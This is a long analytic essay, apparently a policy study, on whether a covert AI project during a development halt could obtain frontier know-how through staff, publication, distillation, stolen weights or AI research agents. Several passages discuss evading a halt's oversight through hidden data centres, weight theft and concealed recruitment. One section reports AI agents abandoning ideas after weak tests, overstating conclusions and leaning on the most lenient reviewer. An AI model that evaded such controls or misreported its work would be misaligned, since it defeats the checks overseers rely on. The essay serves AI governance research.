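DeepSeek, founded in 2023, is the best-documented case. Its first large model, released in January 2024, had 67 billion parameters and beat Meta's Llama 2 on various benchmarks. In May it released V2, a larger model that used only part of its network for each token, and reported that this and other changes had cut training costs by 42.5%. It released the 671-billion-parameter V3 in December, then R1 in January 2025, a reasoning model it rated as comparable to OpenAI's o1.

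Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, examined where DeepSeek's researchers had trained and worked. They looked up the 223 people credited on DeepSeek's first five papers in OpenAlex, a public catalogue of research, and found institutional records for 201. Of these, 111 had only ever belonged to Chinese institutions. Another 49 had belonged to an American institution at some point, 31 of them for just a year.

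Zegart and Johnston also tested the claim that DeepSeek had succeeded with inexperienced staff. The median DeepSeek author had 249 citations, and the median for the 31 people who worked on all five papers was 501. The median for the authors OpenAI listed on its o1 report was 338. By this measure DeepSeek's core team was well established, although citations are a poor guide to skill at training large models, especially in companies that publish little.

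The study's data offer limited support for its description of American training as a transfer of knowledge to China. The list of American institutions includes Google, with one author, but not OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta. A year at an American university may teach somebody a lot about machine learning without teaching them how to run a frontier training project. The list also includes drug companies, a children's hospital and ORCID, the organisation that issues identity numbers to researchers, which suggests that some of the catalogue's records mix authors with other people of the same name. If so, the true number with American experience is probably lower. But the catalogue might also omit jobs at companies where an author published nothing.

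In June 2026 the Hoover Institution extended the analysis to seven papers and 356 authors. Of the 271 with known affiliations, 145 had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions. Thirty-one people had worked on all seven papers.

DeepSeek is therefore some evidence against the second premise, that know-how passes mainly through contact with people who have it. Most of its staff seem never to have worked with anyone at a leading American developer, yet within about two years they were close behind those developers. They probably learned much of what they needed by building one model after another while keeping a core team together. The same people had trained several models by the time they trained V3, and the report on V3 describes a stable run in which they never had to return to an earlier checkpoint.

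That learning was expensive. The $6 million DeepSeek reported for V3 covers only the final training run, and Zegart and Johnston cite estimates that put the true cost of the compute closer to half a billion dollars. DeepSeek also worked openly, so it could recruit from China's best universities, and outsiders could test its models and criticise its methods. A government with a similar budget could try to repeat this in secret, but DeepSeek's success doesn't show how much slower the work would be without those advantages.

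### What publication passes on

DeepSeek published a good deal of what it learned. Alongside R1 it released R1-Zero, a model that had learned to reason through reinforcement learning without first training on worked examples. DeepSeek's paper reported that R1-Zero's answers could be hard to read and sometimes mixed languages. To address these problems, DeepSeek trained R1 on some examples first and then used several further stages of training.

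Published methods can spread quickly. In July 2025, less than seven months after DeepSeek-V3 came out, Moonshot released Kimi K2, which borrowed V3's design. But Moonshot already had experienced engineers and a large supply of chips. A beginner working from the V3 paper would take longer, though nobody has measured how much longer.

A hidden group can read papers without attracting attention, but it depends on what others choose to publish. If a halt stopped publication, the group would be left with the methods already in print.

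### The dispute over distillation

DeepSeek's critics have another, disputed explanation for its speed: that it distilled other companies' models without permission. To distil a model, a developer sends it many questions and trains its own model on the good answers. DeepSeek has openly done this with its own R1 model, using it to improve six smaller models based on Qwen and Llama.

According to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*, OpenAI has suggested that DeepSeek built R1 by distilling o1. If DeepSeek's account of R1-Zero is accurate, copied solutions played no direct part in teaching that model to reason, which counts against the strongest version of this claim. Its base model might still have been trained on text written by other companies' models. Copying is harder to rule out for R1 itself, because its training started with worked examples.

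In February 2026 Anthropic made a broader accusation, that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had used fraudulent accounts to collect answers from its Claude models on a large scale. Anthropic competes with all three, and outsiders can't check its account records. Even if it is right about the accounts, we wouldn't know how much the answers improved anyone's models unless someone trained the same model with and without them.

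Distillation can save a developer much of the trial and error needed to get good behaviour from a model. The developer gets examples of good answers, but not the teacher model's training data or the reasons its makers chose one method over another. The developer also must keep returning to the teacher, or to a newer one, for abilities the examples don't cover. A hidden group distilling a closed model would need accounts and would generate unusual traffic, which the owner might notice. It could distil an open-weight model privately on its own chips, but that model would be some months behind the frontier.

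### What an engineer carries in memory

Hiring is the most direct way to get people who can build the next model. A recruit can give advice from her first day. Former employers sometimes sue, but a recent case shows that the law can do little about knowledge in a person's head.

In September 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, accused OpenAI of obtaining confidential information, including source code, by hiring xAI's staff. Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, dismissed the complaint in February 2026 but allowed xAI to amend it. She wrote that xAI had pointed to eight employees who left for OpenAI at around the same time, but not to any misconduct by OpenAI (quoted in Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code*, 2026).

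The amended complaint focused on Xuechen Li, a former senior xAI engineer who had given a presentation while OpenAI was recruiting him. xAI claimed that OpenAI wanted his knowledge of reinforcement learning and post-training because it was behind in those areas. OpenAI said that Li never worked there and that it never acquired xAI's secrets. Li, whom xAI is suing separately, denies wrongdoing. Lin dismissed the case with prejudice on 15 June, so xAI can't file the same claims again (Stempel, 2026, *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI*).

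xAI filed a notice of appeal on 13 July against the dismissal of its trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI (MLex, *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). OpenAI asked for more than $1 million in legal fees, but Judge Lin refused on 30 September (Konnath, *OpenAI Loses $1M Fee Award After Defeating SpaceXAI Suit*, 2026). She held that xAI's claims had fallen short but were not "objectively specious".

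Lin's reasoning gives employers wide latitude. She called questions about a candidate's earlier work "a routine part of the hiring process", according to MLex's *Musk's xAI loses US trade secret case against OpenAI* (2026). Mondaq's *File First, Pay Later* describes two further difficulties with xAI's claim. xAI alleged that Li had shown or read out a slide marked "confidential", but OpenAI's engineers might have taken the word to refer to the recruitment process. And even if Li did reveal a secret, an employer that only listens has not legally acquired it, because acquisition requires active conduct. The company is usually not liable in such cases, though the candidate may be.

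A company that sues over a trade secret has to identify it clearly enough for the defendant to know what it is accused of taking. This is possible for a file but hardly possible for an engineer's feeling that a training run is about to fail, which she can't put into words herself. Trade-secret law therefore does little to protect tacit knowledge, even though that may be what the new employer values most. The xAI case never reached this problem.

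The company must then show that its rival used the secret. According to Mondaq, developers don't fully understand how their own models work, so an outsider has little chance of tracing an ability to a particular stolen file. Courts sometimes infer copying from the speed of a rival's progress instead. In 2019 a judge ruled for WeRide, a self-driving car company, partly because a firm founded by its former chief executive had demonstrated advanced driving only ten weeks after another key employee left WeRide. WeRide's expert said the firm could not have developed the technology independently in that time.

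This inference works best against a newcomer. OpenAI had trained frontier models for years, so a new ability there might have come from its own research. Scher proposes a similar check during a halt, in which inspectors would test declared developers' models for unexplained gains in capability. It would have the same weakness, because inspectors would struggle to judge how fast a skilled team should improve. They also couldn't apply it to a covert project's models unless they had already found them.

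Being noticed would be a greater concern for a secret project than losing a lawsuit. After several of its engineers left for the same competitor, xAI investigated what they might have taken. People who leave a leading company for an employer they can't name may attract the same attention, though a state could make their departures less conspicuous by recruiting them one at a time or giving them ordinary jobs as cover.

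### Stolen files and stolen weights

Copying files leaves more evidence than carrying knowledge away in memory. In July 2026 Apple sued OpenAI over secrets related to consumer devices. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI* reports Apple's claim that a former engineer kept his work laptop after leaving and used it to download confidential documents. OpenAI says it has no interest in other companies' trade secrets. The court will have specific documents and downloads to examine.

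In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Prosecutors said he had copied confidential documents about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres to a personal account while building ties with technology companies in China. The verdict was about taking the documents, so it doesn't show whether another team could have built a comparable system from them.

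Stolen code, unlike Fuchs's reports, is an exact copy, and its owner may not learn of the theft for months. The code can still be hard to use without colleagues who can explain its odd parts, so it is probably most useful to a project that already has experienced engineers.

Stealing a model's weights gives an outsider the finished model without the wait for an open release. The files can run to terabytes, but someone with unrestricted access could copy them easily. AI Frontiers describes five security levels defined by researchers at RAND, an American research organisation. The highest is meant to withstand the most capable state spy agencies, which may have more than a thousand people working on such operations. Sella Nevo, who led the RAND work, says most staff at AI companies don't need read access to the full weights of a frontier model, so a company could restrict that access without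 isolating everyone.

A stolen model goes out of date as its owner releases better ones, and a thief without the skill to improve it would have to steal again to keep up. During a halt, the copy would stay close to the frontier for much longer, because lawful developers would have stopped making better models. It would still be only a starting point for anyone trying to build a more capable model.

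### How much of the fourth premise survives

A project that only wants to use existing capabilities wouldn't need to hire experts if downloadable models continued to lag the best ones by only a few months. It could wait that long and download a model about as capable as today's best. The lag matters a great deal for hacking. AISI regards it as the time defenders have to prepare before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards.

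How much the need for tacit expertise hinders copying depends on who is doing it. Moonshot's use of DeepSeek's design shows that an experienced team with enough chips can turn published work into a comparable model in months. A new group would first have to build the kind of team that DeepSeek spent years developing. It could save time by starting from an open-weight model, but then it would be modifying someone else's work and would learn less about how to make the original.

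The premise is strongest for a project that wants to advance the frontier. Copying alone can bring a project level with the best existing model, but the copied files contain no tested method for building a better one. A follower can overtake the leader only through its own research, as DeepSeek did in some respects when it found cheaper ways to train. This limit would be more obvious under a halt, because a covert project might close the remaining gap within months of the last public release and then have nobody left to copy.

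Copying helps with this research because a group that starts from a strong open model can put all its scarce compute into experiments. The group would still have to decide which experiments to run and work out why any failed, unless the copied model could do that for it.

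## Whether AI systems can stand in for expert colleagues

A language model learns from a great deal of text that people wrote while working, including bug reports, forum answers, code comments, and logbooks like the one Meta released. Reinforcement learning then trains it on tasks, many of them in programming. If a model absorbs enough expert practice this way, an isolated group could consult it instead of a research community. This possibility directly challenges the fourth premise of the know-how argument. It also weakens the third, because losing contact with experts does little harm to a group that has a good substitute on its own machines.

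An expert colleague answers questions, does part of the work, and judges which experiments are worth running. AI systems have become very good at answering technical questions and writing code. There is much less evidence that they can judge which experiments are worth running, the skill a covert project would find hardest to get elsewhere.

### What a model could absorb

Relational tacit knowledge should be the easiest of Collins's kinds for a model to acquire. It consists of things people could say but usually don't, and in a large enough collection of text somebody has usually said them. A manual may omit that a program has to run twice after a restart, but some user has probably asked about it online. A model trained on both the manual and the question can supply the missing step. This works less well for the largest training runs, because the few people who have worked on them mostly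 discuss them in private.

OpenAI has some evidence that its staff now use AI in this way. Several teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments weren't working. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that attendance fell during 2026 and that one team stopped holding sessions. Posts in a main channel for technical help also became less frequent, and OpenAI doesn't think the questions moved to another channel run by people. Researchers seem to be asking coding agents instead, which are AI models that can run programs, read the results and decide what to do next. But OpenAI's agents can presumably consult the company's code and records, whereas a hidden group's agents would have only what the group had collected.

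A model can't acquire somatic knowledge the way a cyclist does, but AI development needs little of it beyond a trained eye for graphs. A developer could probably teach a model to recognize a failing training run by showing it many past curves and what happened after each. The examples would be hard to get, because runs at the largest scale are rare and their owners keep the records to themselves.

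Collective knowledge is the hardest to assess. Language models became fluent without joining a community, so they may also learn what machine-learning researchers regard as a convincing result. But those standards keep changing, and a trained model's weights stay fixed unless someone retrains it. The model can catch up by reading new papers, as long as people keep publishing them.

### What AI companies report about their own research

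Models have become good at following other researchers' documents. CORE-Bench, a test from 2024, gives an AI system the code and data behind a published paper and asks it to reproduce the results. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the success rate was about 20% in 2024, and that fifteen months later the best systems had essentially solved the test. Independent researchers Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues report a similar trend in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). Their group has found that models with openly available tools reproduce published research far better than they did two years ago. This is useful to an outsider who has every document, but starting with working code makes the task easier than the one the British laser builders faced.

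Anthropic also estimates how much of its own AI research its Claude models do. It rates tasks on a scale devised by Epoch AI, from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the second-highest level, Claude "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at least collaborative, but Claude wasn't fully autonomous in any area Anthropic measured.

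Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, so the figure is partly Claude's assessment of itself. It also measures a share of the work, not of the difficulty. If an agent does nine-tenths of a project but an experienced person has to choose the approach, a group without that person may choose a bad one and waste the agent's work.

In September 2026 OpenAI said it had built an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its research organisation was using 3.1 working days of agent effort for every day of human work. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. Over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at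 least one human intervention, and high-level planning made up a tiny share of what the agents wrote.

These interventions matter a great deal for the know-how argument because the people who corrected OpenAI's agents work at one of the most experienced developers in the world. A hidden group would have to notice the same errors itself, and someone who has never trained a large model may miss errors that are obvious to someone who has trained a dozen. OpenAI doesn't report how much expertise a typical intervention took. If most were as simple as restarting a stuck program, a beginner could make them too.

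Some evidence suggests that models are getting better at choosing what to do next in research. Anthropic took research sessions in which a person had gone wrong and showed a model only the part before the mistake. BeInCrypto's *Anthropic Admits AI Is Learning to Build Better AI Faster Than Expected* reports that Claude Mythos Preview chose a better next step 64% of the time, compared with 51% for an earlier model, Opus 4.5. But every session contained a human mistake, so the result doesn't show how the model would compare with the same researchers in typical sessions. Anthropic also cautions that Claude hasn't yet shown the taste to choose which problems matter most.

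The overall effect on the speed of research is also uncertain. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said in its August 2026 risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster but probably not yet twice as fast. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the company's previous risk report and found its reasoning about automated research inadequate. METR thought the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because the sample was small and people are bad at answering such questions accurately. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked how much AI could speed up research before automating it completely. Likewise, a covert project would benefit from a model that replaced only half of its missing experts.

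### Giving an agent a whole research question

Most tests of how well agents do AI research give them a number to improve. Kirgis and colleagues list several in which agents beat human experts, such as training a model of GPT-2's size more efficiently. An agent can make progress on such a task by trying many things and keeping what works. But researchers also have to decide what to measure and when to give up.

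To test this, Kirgis and colleagues found two teams that had written papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but hadn't made them public. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt and whether developers can control them, and the other was about a detector that would warn when the data given to a certain kind of model had changed in character. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 received the central question of each paper, six days, $3,000 of model use, rented chips for experiments and web access. The two teams then graded the agent's papers as conference reviewers would, on a scale from 1 to 6.

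The agents did all the engineering. They searched the literature, repaired faulty machines, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote finished papers. People had to fix a bug in the software connecting the model to its tools, and they extended the deadline and asked for clearer writing. Before the experiment, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered the question had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve, so even specialists had underestimated them.

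The papers received grades of 2 and 1, both clear rejections. The original authors found the agents' first ideas sensible and similar to their own early ideas, but the agents abandoned those ideas after small, weak tests. One agent had planned to explore for 36 to 48 hours but stopped after five. The other ruled out six approaches to the detector in fourteen hours, with 110 hours left, and then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap".

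The Glasgow physicists had a similar weakness before their Moscow colleague taught them patience with the sapphire measurements. Researchers need to know how much failure is normal before they can interpret a failure. Published papers plausibly leave this knowledge out, because they seldom mention the weeks in which nothing worked. If so, a model trained mostly on papers would judge poorly when to persist.

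The agents could also send drafts to an AI reviewer and to outside reviewing tools, which found many of the faults that the human experts later found. But the reviewers listed the serious faults among many trivial ones, and the agents tended to add caveats instead of redesigning their experiments. When the outside tools disagreed, both agents gave too much weight to the most lenient one. The agents seem to have had most of the relevant standards spelled out for them without being able to tell which were decisive. Both papers were bad, so it is unclear whether the AI reviewers can recognise good work or would have rejected any paper.

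Kirgis and colleagues repeated the detector experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own software. This agent found more realistic data but still made no original contribution, and it spent its whole $3,000 in just over two days. The failures therefore don't seem to be limited to one company's model.

Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the work, and they may have favoured their own approach to the question. Some of the study's leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself uncontrollably, and they acknowledge that this could have affected its design. But bias alone does not easily explain the low grades, because both papers exceeded the conference's page limit and relied on small or artificial datasets.

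Newer models might do better. Kirgis and colleagues plan further tests with Opus 5 and Fable 5, which Anthropic released later. R&D World reports Anthropic's figures for a benchmark of scientific tasks for agents, on which Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, scored 52.6% and GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the study, scored 22.4%. Anthropic sells Fable, so it has an interest in the comparison. A higher score on set tasks also might not mean better judgement about an open question, since the agents in the study could already do the set tasks.

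The study's grades are less relevant to a covert project than they appear, because the agents worked without a human research leader. A covert project would employ scientists, and any competent one could have told the agent that its dataset was too small or that it still had four days left. The results are strong evidence that a mid-2026 agent could not lead such a project, but they don't show how well people who are capable but have never worked at a leading developer would do with the agent's help.

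### A laboratory trial with novices

No published experiment has given an AI model to isolated AI engineers and measured what they gained. The best controlled test of whether models can pass expertise to people comes from biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked on five tasks that model how a laboratory produces a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a virus that researchers often use to carry genes into cells. They were trained in safety and in using AI models but not in laboratory technique, and the organisers blocked email and messaging so that they couldn't ask an expert.

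Half the participants, chosen at random, could use the internet but no AI. The other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous questions. The main outcome was completing the three core tasks, which 4 of 77 people (5.2%) did in the AI group and 5 of 76 (6.6%) did in the internet group. This difference could easily be due to chance.

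So few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. They calculate that, at the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. After seeing the results, they combined all the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have slightly reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it.

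Other results suggest a modest benefit. A larger share of the AI group reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded in growing human cells, compared with 55.3% in the internet group, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. Among people who attended nearly every session, the difference in cell growing was larger and unlikely to be due to chance, but this was one of several comparisons.

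The cell-growing result poses another problem for the know-how argument. Hong and colleagues had expected the task to be hard for beginners, because people usually learn from a mentor how to keep cells sterile and recognize healthy ones. More than half of the internet group succeeded without a mentor or AI. Participants in both groups said YouTube had helped them most, more than any single model. Videos can show things that are hard to put into words, so some knowledge that once required a visit to a laboratory no longer does.

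The AI models did badly at choosing materials and analysing genetic sequences, a task that seems to depend much less on manual skill. They often gave wrong answers, and the novices couldn't tell. The AI group requested its first materials sooner than the internet group but was no more likely to request the right ones. Much of this failure was therefore one of explicit knowledge.

### Why written tests look better

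Before the trial began, models had done very well on written tests in the same field. Hong and colleagues chose the models for their trial partly by their scores on the Virology Capabilities Test (2025), which asks about practical problems in virology laboratories. They also cite research in which leading models outperformed experts on written tests of laboratory planning and troubleshooting. Someone who had read only the test results might well have expected the AI group to do much better than it did.

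The written tests and the trial measure different things. Experts write the test questions, using the correct technical terms and including the details that matter. A novice looking at a dish of dying cells doesn't know which details to mention and may not realise that anything is wrong. A test also scores each answer separately, while a procedure can fail because of one bad step. If a model gives the right answer nine times in ten and a procedure depends on ten answers, all ten will be right only about 35% of the time. Experts catch many of the mistakes but novices mostly can't, which may explain why the same model could help a trained researcher much more than a beginner.

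The trial may also have understated what a determined novice could do. Participants had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model. But participants who used the models more did not do noticeably better at growing cells, so more use alone might not have helped. The models also dated from mid-2025, more than a year before October 2026, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as the worst case for newer models.

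A covert AI project would probably benefit more from AI than these novices did. Its staff would be trained engineers, so they would ask better questions and recognise more of the wrong answers. The AI could also do much of the work, since it takes place on a computer, and the engineers would discover mistakes within hours through small failed experiments. But they would be more like the novices when planning their first very large run, because they wouldn't have seen enough such runs to know when the AI's advice was wrong.

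### The claim that only compute would be needed

If AI systems become good enough at research, an isolated group might not need skilled staff. Scher argues that most AI research needs both human experts and compute until AI models are good enough at it, after which "only compute is needed". He worries most about secret data centres because they could run both the experiments and the AI researchers. An AI researcher is also easy to copy, and it is harder to detect than a person, who can resign or report the project.

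A similar argument has appeared in the study of nuclear proliferation. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, suggest that AI may soon reduce the tacit knowledge needed to build a bomb, perhaps within a few years in the worst case. Montgomery, whom they cite, is more doubtful because states have often struggled to absorb new technologies into their nuclear programmes. Allison and Herzog reply that general-purpose AI is different, since most countries will already have people who use it every day.

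To explore what would happen if AI replaced scarce expertise, Allison and Herzog subtract an index of the world's ability to detect nuclear programmes from an index of a state's ability to hide one. They start detection at 50 and concealment at 20, then simulate how quickly AI might close the gap. The starting values and growth rates are assumptions, and Allison and Herzog don't present the simulation as a forecast. Because it assumes that AI replaces scarce expertise, it isn't evidence that AI will do so.

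Scher raises the first objection to his own claim. He writes that automating forbidden research would probably take both unmonitored chips and the weights of a sufficiently capable model. The project could download an open-weight model if a capable enough one came out before a halt. If only closed models were good enough, the project would have to steal one, and Scher doubts that company security would stop a well-resourced state.

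Using a closed model through its owner's service would be less satisfactory, because the owner might notice the questions and can limit what the model does. Kirgis and colleagues couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model, Fable 5, because Anthropic had restricted its ability to do frontier AI research.

The date of a halt would therefore matter a great deal. If governments stopped development before any model could do such research, there would be nothing suitable to steal. Scher suggests keeping new models below that level by requiring, for example, that programming make up no more than 5% of their training data and that they score below some limit on tests of AI research. He concedes that nobody can yet establish the full extent of a model's abilities, so a model that met these requirements might still be able to do the research.

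A stolen model could also contain know-how that was never in any document. If a developer trained a model on its engineers' private discussions, their code and the records of its large runs, the model might answer many of the questions a newcomer would otherwise have to ask those engineers. Unlike the readers of Fuchs's reports, the thief could keep asking it new questions for years. This would greatly weaken the second premise, that know-how passes mainly through contact with people. It is a possibility rather than a documented case, and it depends on how much of the engineers' judgement the records capture.

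Running the model takes chips as well. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's median researcher, ranked by agent use, was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. The heaviest tenth used more than $7,000. Fifty people in a hidden project would use about $7.5 million worth over 250 working days at the median rate, or about $87.5 million at the higher rate. A government could afford either, and running a model presumably costs less than the customer price. But the project would have to run the model on its own hidden chips, and chips running an AI researcher would not be available for that researcher's experiments.

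Scher's claim allows for this, since he says chips are what the project would still need. He also notes that nobody has publicly established how far compute limits frontier research. OpenAI says compute may become a more important limit as other bottlenecks shrink. A covert project might then have more promising ideas than it could test, and its shortage of chips would hold it back more than its shortage of people. This supports the critics who have always said that compute is the real barrier.

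Finally, judgement about large experiments may stay scarce after most other research skills have become easy to obtain. Developers can let a model practise a programming task many times, but the largest training runs are too expensive for that. A model would have to learn about them from a few records or apply what it had learned from small runs, as human researchers also try to do. The agents in the NeurIPS experiments judged even small experiments badly, so there is some reason to doubt they could judge large ones well.

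Models also don't yet learn well from their own experience on a project. Kirgis and colleagues cite an Epoch AI experiment in which leading models played a complex board game, kept notes on what they had learned, and were no better after 30 attempts. A human engineer would expect to improve a good deal over 30 training runs. A covert project could retrain its model on the project's own results, but with only one or two large runs a year it would have few results to use.

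### Evidence that the barrier had gone

A covert project would have able engineers who had never worked on a frontier model, using whatever AI they could run themselves. No existing study tests that combination. The companies' figures describe agents working with some of the world's most experienced researchers. Kirgis and colleagues tested agents without a human leader, and Hong and colleagues tested beginners in another field.

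A direct test would give several such teams the same chips and published material, and ask them to train a large model. Some teams would get no further help, some an AI system on their own machines, and the rest colleagues from a leading developer. If the teams with AI needed no more compute or time than the teams with those colleagues, know-how would no longer be a serious barrier to copying at that scale. To show the same for advancing the frontier, the teams would have to find an unpublished method that still worked in a much larger run. The test would be expensive, and publishing it might help the projects that governments want to stop.

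Repeating the NeurIPS experiment on many unpublished papers, with graders who didn't know which ones came from an AI, could provide cheaper evidence. If agents regularly matched the human teams, judgement in small-scale research would no longer be scarce, though large runs would remain an open question. Benchmark scores can't settle the matter because, as *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) argues, they may not reflect how far companies have automated their research. The paper proposes tracking other measures, such as the share of a company's research spending that goes on capital. That share would rise if machines replaced researchers, but it would also rise if chips became more expensive. The pay of experienced researchers might be a better indicator, since companies would have little reason to keep paying so much for their judgement if AI could supply it.

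## What isolation does to a research project

The third premise of the know-how argument is that a covert project lacks contact with people who already have the know-how. Even if AI systems replace some of that contact, the project may be unable to read what others discover, it may have nobody outside to talk to, and its managers may forbid staff to tell one another what they are doing. People call all three isolation, but a project can suffer from one without the others.

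### Three ways of being cut off

A project is cut off from outside results if it can't read what other researchers have found. Pure examples are hard to find because scientists who meet tend to talk, but today's AI companies come fairly close. An engineer at one leading developer can't read how a rival trained its best model, but she can meet the rival's engineers at conferences, and she may work for the rival next year.

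A project is cut off from outside people if its staff can't discuss their work with them. In the early 1970s, for example, mathematicians at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, could read published mathematics and one another's secret papers, but they couldn't tell a friend at a university what they were working on.

Secrecy rules can keep a project's own members apart. This happened to American research on atomic weapons in 1942, before Los Alamos opened. *Who Was Oppenheimer?*, by Thorpe and Shapin, describes work scattered over eight universities and institutes, where the staff still had ordinary libraries and colleagues in other fields. The official policy, compartmentalization, let each person know only what his task required. Leo Szilard, a physicist in Chicago, complained that he and his old friend Edward Teller had orders to withhold information from each other. He thought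 this spoiled even their conversations about unrestricted subjects.

A covert AI project today could read anything on the internet, so it would start with better access to results than most isolated groups of the past. But it would lose most of its conversations with outsiders, and its managers would have to decide how far to separate staff from one another. A global halt would also deprive both hidden and lawful researchers of new results.

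### The break in scientific exchange after 1914

Papers that cite the best recent research are more likely to become widely cited themselves, but this doesn't prove that reading the best research helps. Highly productive scientists may just cite one another, as VoxEU's *The importance of frontier knowledge for the generation of ideas* points out. A better test would use an event that cut scientists off from this research for reasons unrelated to their ability.

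In *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018) studied what happened when the First World War split the scientific world into an Allied camp, led by Britain, France and later the United States, and a Central camp, led by Germany. After the war, Allied scientists boycotted their former enemies until 1926. Before the war, a leading German chemistry journal reached Harvard's library about 26 days after publication. In 1917 it took about 500 days, and in 1923 it still took about 100. Scientists held 443 large international congresses between 1900 and 1914 but only seven from 1915 to 1918, and organisers excluded Germans from every international conference in 1919.

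Iaria and colleagues combined two worldwide lists of university professors, from 1900 and 1914, with the papers in 160 leading journals up to 1930. They found that the share of citations going to recent research from the enemy camp in World War I fell by about 85% relative to citations of research from home. Scientists went on citing foreign work from before the war, which suggests that they mostly didn't know about the newer work, rather than knowing about it and refusing to cite it. The titles of papers from the two camps also became less alike, which suggests that their research diverged.

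To find out whether this made scientists less productive, Iaria and colleagues followed 8,734 people who held university posts by 1914. The heart of their calculation is

papers per year = β₁ × OUT × POST + β₂ × IN × POST + scientist effect + year effect + controls.

OUT uses citations to measure how much a scientist's field and country relied on top research from the enemy camp before the war. IN does the same for research from foreign countries on the scientist's own side. POST is 1 after 1914 and 0 before. The scientist effect accounts for some people always publishing more than others, and the year effect removes disruption that hit everyone equally. If losing access to enemy research did harm, β₁ should be negative.

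Before the war, 32% of American biochemists' citations to top research went to work from the enemy camp, mainly Germany, compared with 6% for American biologists. The table shows the estimated change after 1914 for a field like biochemistry relative to one like biology, with top research defined as the most-cited 1%.

| Measure | Estimated relative change |
|---|---|
| Papers in leading journals | 0.15 fewer per scientist per year, or 33% |
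| Yearly chance of publishing work that led to a Nobel nomination | Down by 0.001, about the whole of the prewar chance |
| New scientific words introduced in titles | Down by 0.07 standard deviations |
| Use of those words in later American patents | Down by 0.05 standard deviations |

The new words, such as "isotope" and "magnetron", are a proxy for new concepts. They matter because a group could publish fewer papers without having fewer ideas. Iaria and colleagues found declines in both papers and new words. The Nobel result rests on only 234 nominees, so its direction is more reliable than its exact size.

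Iaria and colleagues also checked whether other effects of the war could explain the results. Leaving out chemists, many of whom had worked on poison gas, made little difference. Neither did allowing for war deaths, or counting only papers in journals from a scientist's own camp. They checked more than 6,500 obituaries and found that scientists who relied on foreign research were not especially likely to die in the war.

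It is harder to explain why the output of the worst-affected scientists had still not recovered by 1930, relative to the others, even though German journals were arriving at Harvard almost as quickly as before by 1927. They may have lost several years of training and contacts that couldn't be made up quickly, or something besides lost access may have been holding them back. The losses associated with foreign countries on a scientist's own side were also about half as large as those associated with the enemy camp, but with the 1% measure the data can't firmly distinguish the two.

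### What the wartime study measures

The war cut off journals and conferences together, so the study can't show how much of the harm came from losing access to papers and how much from losing personal contact. Iaria and colleagues do recommend personal contact, especially for learning which of the millions of published papers are important, but they cite other research to support this. A covert project that keeps its internet connection might therefore be harmed much less than these scientists were if access to papers mattered most, but only slightly less if conversation did.

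The study also compares fields with one another rather than comparing isolated scientists with a world in which the war never happened. Even the scientists who lost most could still talk to colleagues at home and read their work. The study measures university science rather than the speed of an organised project with a fixed goal. A weapons team that needs to make one device work may care little about how many new concepts it introduces.

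The most useful finding for AI may be that losing access to the top 1% of papers reduced output at least twice as much as losing access to the top 3%. If AI is similar, a hidden group could ignore most published research with little loss of output, provided it could tell which few papers to read. Recognizing them takes judgement that people usually learn from experienced colleagues.

It is less clear whether able researchers suffer more from isolation than ordinary ones. In the study, scientists who had published more than the median before the war lost 5 to 15 times as much output as the rest, but they had much more output to lose. The less productive scientists lost a larger share of their prewar output. Recruiting only excellent people may therefore not protect a project from the effects of isolation.

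### Open discussion inside the fence at Los Alamos

Los Alamos was strictly isolated from the outside but allowed a good deal of freedom inside. According to the US Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security*, a guarded fence surrounded the laboratory's technical area and a second surrounded the whole community. Officials censored the mail, and for most of the war residents could leave the immediate area only in an emergency. A physicist who arrived in early 1943 had to find an unmarked office in Santa Fe before anyone would tell him how to reach the site.

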